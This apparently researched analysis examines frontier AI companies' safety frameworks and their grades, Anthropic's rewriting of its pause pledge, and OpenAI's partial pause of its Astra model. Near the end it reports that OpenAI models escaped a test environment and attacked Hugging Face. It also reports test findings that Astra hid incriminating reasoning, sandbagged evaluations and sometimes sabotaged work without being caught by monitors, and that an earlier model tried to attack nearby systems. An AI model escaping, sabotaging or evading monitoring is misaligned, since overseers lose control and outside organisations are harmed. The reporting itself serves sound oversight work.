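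| Company | Thresholds (METR) | Halts deployment (METR) | Halts development (METR) | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
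| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

The two methods agree quite well. The six frameworks with all three elements also have the highest scores, with Amazon level with Microsoft.

Anthropic's 34% is a score against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call "aspirational", not the share of its promises that it kept. The companies in Seoul did not promise to meet the standards of nuclear power. A more useful comparison is with what other AI companies have already written, because a company can't easily argue that a rule is impractical when a competitor has published it. A company that copied the best-scoring passage on each criterion from the existing frameworks would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where it would score 75%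 against a median of 20%.

Some gaps affect the Seoul promise directly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because it set limits using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has crossed such a limit, although the Seoul text says they should be able to. Most companies also avoided firm commitments to significant actions such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

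There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. First, the graders came from SaferAI, which also helped write G42's third-placed framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and good advice may simply have produced a good framework, but SaferAI's advisers and graders presumably value similar things. Second, the ranking depends on grading only the frameworks. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind because it made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a company's wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

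The scores are also partly out of date, because Anthropic, Meta and xAI have all replaced their frameworks since the summer of 2025. For Anthropic, the scores cover version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The most recent comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers far more than frameworks. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas closest to their expertise, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, and then averaged the six results.

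| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Seoul promise to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Published |
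| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Signed, not published |

The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. On the institute's American scale, a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a D- is worth 0.7. The overall grades fit a rule of rounding down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Rounding to the nearest grade would leave Mistral as the only company with an F. Inconsistent rounding may also explain why the report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The numerical scores are a better guide and show a large gap between the top three companies and everyone below Meta.

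The framework grades are more relevant to the Seoul promise. The experts gave xAI, which has a framework, a grade only one step higher than those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. They found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releasing models, and they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. The experts saw serious weaknesses even in the better frameworks, noting that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group and that it's unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' approval.

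The Future of Life Institute's own experts assigned these grades, but the institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, so the two organizations' grades are not fully independent. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would have given.

The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. It organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed the 2025 call and whether the company answered the institute's survey. When the grades came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of the seven graders, David Krueger, had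 started the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk.

The effect of those two indicators is probably small. They are two of ten in one of the six areas, so if the experts weighted everything equally, they would determine this share of the overall score:

2/10 × 1/6 = 1/30, or about 3%

That is at most 0.14 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so the order at the top would not change. But Z.ai, which answered the survey, leads Alibaba Cloud, which did not, by only 0.01. Z.ai's chief executive also signed the superintelligence statement, but the company has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. The institute chose both the indicators and the experts, and people who fear catastrophe from AI may grade more harshly than others would. This would lower every company's grade but not necessarily change the order.

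Expert graders are good at finding what a document lacks, such as a way to measure a threshold or someone with the authority to enforce it, and they can compare one company's wording with another's. Their grades are a much less reliable measure of how safe a company is. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts behind a C agreed or were split between B and D. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for each of the 780 judgements, so readers can check the ones they doubt.

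Changes between editions are hard to interpret too. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in July 2026, but it had skipped the survey for the first time, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

### Why publishing was the easy part

A company can publish a framework without changing anything about the models it builds. It writes the document itself, chooses its own thresholds, and decides how precisely to describe them. The number of companies that met each part of the promise falls as the requirements become more demanding:

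| Step | Companies, out of twenty |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Included capability thresholds | 9 |
| Also included conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |

Nobody has a reliable count of how many companies follow their frameworks. The institute's index lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating is based on the company's own survey answer.

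xAI shows how little a published document can guarantee. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised in Seoul to disclose what its models could do. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded specific thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. METR still counts it as having thresholds, because it describes measures that xAI "may utilize".

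Withholding a model is the most expensive part of the Seoul promise, because it could lose a company revenue and let competitors get ahead. That part is conditional, so a company can publish its framework years before it has to withhold a model. By July 2026 the index's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

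## How companies rewrote their promises to pause

A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, before it ever had to pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also have policies that allow them to continue if their rivals do. Axios reported that reviewers for the AI Safety Index accused all four companies of "moving the goalposts", but they gave up different things at different times.

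### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, while ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the level its models had reached.

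This was close to a unilateral pledge. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic made this exception much wider in version 2.0, in October 2024. Under the new version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. From that point the pledge was conditional, although Anthropic still described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

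Anthropic also relaxed some rules after failing to follow them. In a review of its first year under the rules, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true. It also had not designed its tests in one area to show the promised sixfold buffer between the models it tested and potentially dangerous ones, and it replaced the buffer with a looser requirement. Both lapses were small, and Anthropic reported them itself.

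A more consequential revision came in March 2025, when version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time the company built models at the level below. Anthropic called the promise unnecessarily complex. Under it, the tests for ASL-4 would have been due within about two months, because Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May. In version 2.2, released that same month, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that they would be more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal it.

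| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training or delay release | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause; explain publicly why benefits justify the risks |
| Rivals | May loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency" | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Will delay only if clearly ahead, or to match rivals that are all demonstrably safe |
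| Tests for the next safety level | Define them before building models at the current level | Same promise, dropped in version 2.1 | No fixed levels for future models |
| Regular checks | Tests every three months | Tests every six months | Risk report every three to six months |
| AI that speeds up AI research | No threshold | Thresholds for replacing an entry-level researcher and for dramatic acceleration | One threshold, for a doubling in the pace of AI progress |
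| Security against state-backed theft | Mostly left for later | Part of the planned ASL-4 standard | Recommended for the whole industry |

### What replaced the pledge in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Most of the stricter safeguards for future models are now recommendations, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

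Part of the old pledge survives in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to try seriously to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

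Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in the most likely situation, where several companies have similar models and at least one has weak safeguards. Even if every rival were careful, Anthropic might struggle to prove it. If there were four rivals and an independent 80% chance of finding strong evidence about each one's safeguards, the chance of finding it for all four would be about 41% (0.8⁴).

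According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. They say it now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic has revised the text four more times. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, as any company is. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The appendix on competitors remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as the latest version in December.

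The rewrite had no obvious legal consequences. Anthropic had written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's research, describes that framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause pledge without changing the document the law requires it to follow.

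### Goals, risk reports and outside reviewers

In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The company promises to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. It has met several goals so far. By April 2026 it had launched research projects on unusually ambitious forms of security and finished an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also records that by 6 October, almost three months early, the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The system had to find at least as much as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a reward scheme for outsiders.

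These goals are easier to check than most of the White House commitments because they have dates and a stated test. But Anthropic chose them itself, expected to achieve them, and decides whether it has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports another goal that is due soon, which is to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by January 15, 2027.

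Anthropic also began publishing risk reports, which cover its public models and some that it uses only internally. In them, it must assess the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose similar dangers anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. Unless the trust requests one, a review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

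METR has reviewed parts of the August 2026 report, on terms that varied considerably. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their work or redact any of it, though it did neither. In version 3.0, Anthropic had promised that reviewers in a compulsory review could publish anything that was not confidential. The veto fell short of that standard, although the standard may not have applied to this review.

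METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that it had made redactions. Outsiders now get an independent opinion that they did not get under the old policy, but they can't check much of the evidence behind it.

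### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's old pledge has come closest to a test over AI that accelerates AI research, for which its policy had two thresholds from March 2025. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. If a model could cause "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic had to provide security stronger than ASL-3, as Stein-Perlman noted. The company defined dramatic acceleration as making two years of typical progress in one. It estimated that effective training compute, which accounts for both better algorithms and more hardware, had been growing about 35-fold a year. Two years' growth would therefore be 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold.

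On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the researcher threshold, but that reaching it was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic removed the threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which gave the public some of the analysis that an affirmative case would have contained.

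Anthropic kept the threshold for acceleration but reworded it. In its August risk report, it estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

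On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website two days later. Under the current policy, Anthropic does not have to pause, but it now has to pursue ambitious security research, record and analyse all its critical AI development work, test its models' alignment more systematically, and report on the results.

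Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might have had to pause. It may not have met that version's threshold, which was defined differently from the current one. The current threshold compares progress in AI abilities with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. If Anthropic had met the old threshold, it would have needed security stronger than ASL-3. Without that security, it would have had to pause or use the exception for rivals, less than nine months after it dropped the pledge.

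### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, published in December 2023, OpenAI had promised to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to stop developing any model whose remaining risk was "critical". The new clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 clause was similar but did not require the company to stay safer than the rival.

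Google DeepMind's pledge was weaker from the start. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, it wrote that if a model came close to a dangerous ability before safeguards were ready, it would put the model on hold or take other measures, such as developing more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, it said its response might include a hold, and that its own use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both publicly suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

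In its first framework, since replaced, Meta promised to stop developing a model only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack and the company could not reduce the risk. This pledge also depended on what rivals did, because it would not apply if a competitor had already released a model that made the attack possible.

### Anthropic's reasons, and a forecast from 2024

Anthropic (2026) said it had expected its thresholds to create agreement about when models became dangerous. Instead, its models reached a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

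Anthropic also found that governments were acting more slowly than it had hoped and that the later safeguards might not be achievable. The research institute RAND has described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

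The ambiguity is a good reason to change the tests, but not to proceed when Anthropic knows its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic justifies that with an argument about competitors. It says that if it paused and others did not, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

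Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had another concern. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a ruinous pause. He does not believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure. The November declaration gives his argument some support, since Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold when many researchers were still unsure. But the announcement also had much milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks it might otherwise withhold.

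Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, published on 29 July 2024. They wrote that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training the best models costs so much that only profit-seeking investors and technology companies can pay for it, and that such backers would not fund a company that might refuse to release an expensive model. Nobody outside the company could enforce the policy, and they doubted that public pressure would do so.

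Almost nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped the part of its policy most likely to cost it money. The forecast looks right, though it is hard to score because it gave no date or probability. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and added new reports, so "discarded" is too strong for the policy as a whole. Anthropic blamed competition from other developers, while Hermle and Leicht had emphasised investors. The two explanations are compatible because investors can take their money to a competitor.

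Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had said there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz reports that the market's probability had fallen to about 0% by the time of his article.

### Why pausing alone is costly

The argument about competitors is easier to examine as a game between two labs. Each lab either pauses or races, and the invented scores below show how good each outcome is for that lab.

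| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both labs would rather pause together than race together. But whatever B does, A gets one point more by racing: 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. If A pledges unilaterally to pause and keeps its pledge, B will race to get 4, leaving A with 0. Without the pledge, both would race and A would get 1. The pledge therefore leaves A one point worse off and gives B no reason to pause.

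Now suppose that each lab pledges to pause only if the other does. B could cheat by racing in secret. Let p be the probability that A detects this and answers by racing. B then gets 1 with probability p and 4 otherwise, so on average cheating earns:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

An honest pause earns 3. Cheating does not pay if:

4 − 3p ≤ 3, so p ≥ 1/3

The conditional pledge holds only if A is likely enough to detect cheating and respond to it. If A has a 60% chance of detecting cheating and a 50% chance of then racing, p is 30% and cheating earns 3.1, slightly more than honesty. If the chance of racing is 80% instead, p rises to 48% and cheating earns 2.56, less than honesty.

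The one-third figure depends on the scores. If racing alone were worth 10 points, p would have to be at least 7/9, or about 78%. False alarms would also raise the minimum. If A wrongly suspected an honest B 10% of the time, and both then raced, B would average 2.8 points by being honest, and p would have to be at least 40%.

Anthropic's 2024 policy resembled a pledge to pause unless a rival raced, meaning that it went ahead without adequate safeguards. The current policy is closer to a pledge to race unless there is strong evidence that rivals are being careful. If two labs couldn't see what each other was doing and both kept the older kind of pledge, they would both pause and each get a payoff of 3, although either could gain by cheating. Under the newer kind, both would race and each get 1, even if both were willing to pause.

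The game leaves out several things that could change the result:

- The scores measure what is good for the labs, which may not be good for the public. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would be worse for both, but the game can't show that.
- A lab that feared a catastrophe might not want to race alone. If racing alone were worth 2 points instead of 4, both labs could pause without any monitoring, because cheating would lose them a point.
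- Breaking a pledge can cost a company trust and staff. In the game, any penalty above one point makes keeping a unilateral pledge worthwhile. Mowshowitz argues that public anger was supposed to be this penalty.
- Real labs have more than one rival, and they may detect cheating too late to catch up.
- A pause can influence people outside the game. Williams and Freund think that one by Anthropic would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act.

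A company may also stop for its own reasons, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Governments could also change the scores by making every developer meet the same rules. Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic really believed in the collective problem, it should push harder for regulation. The company has since moved in that direction. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to play a larger role because transparency alone is "no longer sufficient". Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. But Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked bill the company had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

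### Whether a rewrite breaks a promise

Anthropic always reserved the right to change its policy, as Karnofsky (2026) stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but he concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Mowshowitz believes Anthropic broke its promises, because people relied on them. When a critic complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused such critics of not having read it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that the company had used its pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when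 governments might have considered stricter ones.

An Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, accepted part of this. He wrote that the company and many of its staff had shown poor judgement by presenting the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they proved to be, and that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He also disclosed that staff had widespread access to early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, thirteen months before the announcement. Anthropic published two more versions with the pledge intact in the meantime. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the change only shortly before its release, but outsiders deciding whether to trust the pledge during 2025 would still have wanted to know that staff were already discussing its replacement.

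Several of the harshest critics still think Anthropic was right to change the text. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said the company should abandon it and also face the consequences of having promised it. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the pledge or editing it just before a release.

Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's change negatively at first, then more positively. In their view, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception for rivals when the pledge became inconvenient, or drop the pledge openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the public had lost less than it appeared. They still expect the change to make the release of models with unacceptable risks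 more likely, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

Thomas thinks the new policy is a substantial improvement and wants critics to examine whether it works. Mowshowitz doubts that it will motivate the company as effectively as a rule that could stop a release. Anthropic lends his view some support by crediting the old requirements with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. In a follow-up article, Mowshowitz adds that the exact wording matters less than it used to, because Anthropic designed the new policy to be flexible.

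An announced revision is best treated as a third outcome, separate from keeping a promise and breaking it. If revisions counted as kept promises, any company could achieve a perfect record by deleting promises before they fell due. Counting them as broken promises would treat Anthropic the same as a company that secretly released a model it had promised to withhold, and would discourage companies from correcting mistaken rules. Anthropic also gave its reasons publicly, as the Seoul commitments require.

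How much a revision matters depends on whether the new text requires less and how soon the old text would have applied. Anthropic gave up little when it extended its testing interval. But when it removed the researcher threshold, two weeks after saying it could hardly rule out having reached it, it avoided a duty that might soon have applied. The pause pledge was the most important promise it rewrote. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at serious cost to itself.

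## Company promises that came due

Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge before it ever had to pause, so nobody can know whether it would have kept the original. A few other promises did come due, most importantly OpenAI's promise to halt development of any model with extreme hacking abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it might have built such a model and stopped part of the work for a few weeks. It kept most of its promise, although a serious security incident had already given it a reason to stop.

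### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

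If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI had not decided on those standards when it made the promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

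The wording is vague in ways that mattered later. "Further development" could mean all work on a model or only the training that makes it more capable. OpenAI also sets the standard itself, and no outsider has to agree that the safeguards are good enough before work resumes. Its leaders can overrule its safety advisers, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

### The Astra pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other organisations. Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was still developing, was not involved. The table shows what OpenAI did over the following weeks.

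| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Suspended some research involving code and internet tools, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported the two-week pause, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
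| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the July incident and the early findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

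The two-week pause probably had little to do with the promise about Critical models. OpenAI described the pause as finished on 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August. But the company did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the evening of 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that staff had also told a security conference that week that OpenAI was slowing its testing while it improved security.

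OpenAI's explanations differ slightly. Forlini quotes the company as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company took the two-week pause after the incident to strengthen its training systems.

The measures OpenAI announced on 7 August are much more clearly connected to the framework. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold. It moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first.

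### How far OpenAI followed its framework

Whether OpenAI kept its promise in full depends partly on when the promise took effect. The framework calls for a halt when a model reaches the Critical threshold. On 7 August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and it did not declare the model Critical until 1 September. By then it had written stricter security requirements and put many of them in place. If the promise took effect only with that declaration, OpenAI had nothing left to halt and had acted more than three weeks before it needed to.

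On a stricter reading, the promise came due on 7 August, because a company that can wait for certainty could keep developing a dangerous model while it runs more tests. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra then. It let training and evaluations continue if they met the new requirements, and it was still building some of the required protections. Under this reading, OpenAI partly kept its promise.

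Allowing some work to continue was arguably reasonable, because developers need to run a model to measure its abilities and test its safeguards. A complete halt could have left OpenAI knowing less about Astra. But the framework's rule for Critical cyber models makes no such exception, and OpenAI decided how to apply the rule after it had a model it might cover. On 18 August, OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together.

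The framework's clause about less careful rivals also gave OpenAI a possible way out, but OpenAI did not use it in its announcements. According to *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), Nick Mo, chief executive of the security company Ridge Security, argued that models anyone can download already had similar abilities. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards anyway.

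### How OpenAI resumed work and released Astra

The largest run OpenAI paused was for future versions of Astra, so it could finish preparing the current version during the pause. It restarted the run on 28 August, three weeks after its announcement about Critical abilities. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the model's release on 3 September. Selected organisations got the model first, and OpenAI planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days. A small group of testers got the strongest cybersecurity functions, with wider access for defenders to follow. The release came 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, so it is unclear how much of that time was delay.

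Most of the evidence that the safeguards were good enough comes from OpenAI's own tests:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%.
- In tests that tempted a model to attack nearby systems instead of doing its assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards. Astra never did.
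- In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to mention anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests where it had asked the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules overall. Still, monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on when it decided to resume work.

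### What the pause cost

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate does not cover the delayed training.

The monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it uses computing equal to about 20% of the model use being monitored. If the monitors share a fixed supply of chips with the models, the company can do about 17% less work with them:

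1 − 1/1.20 ≈ 0.17

The restrictions on Astra's cyber functions may also have cost OpenAI sales. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would keep customers from doing some legitimate work fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

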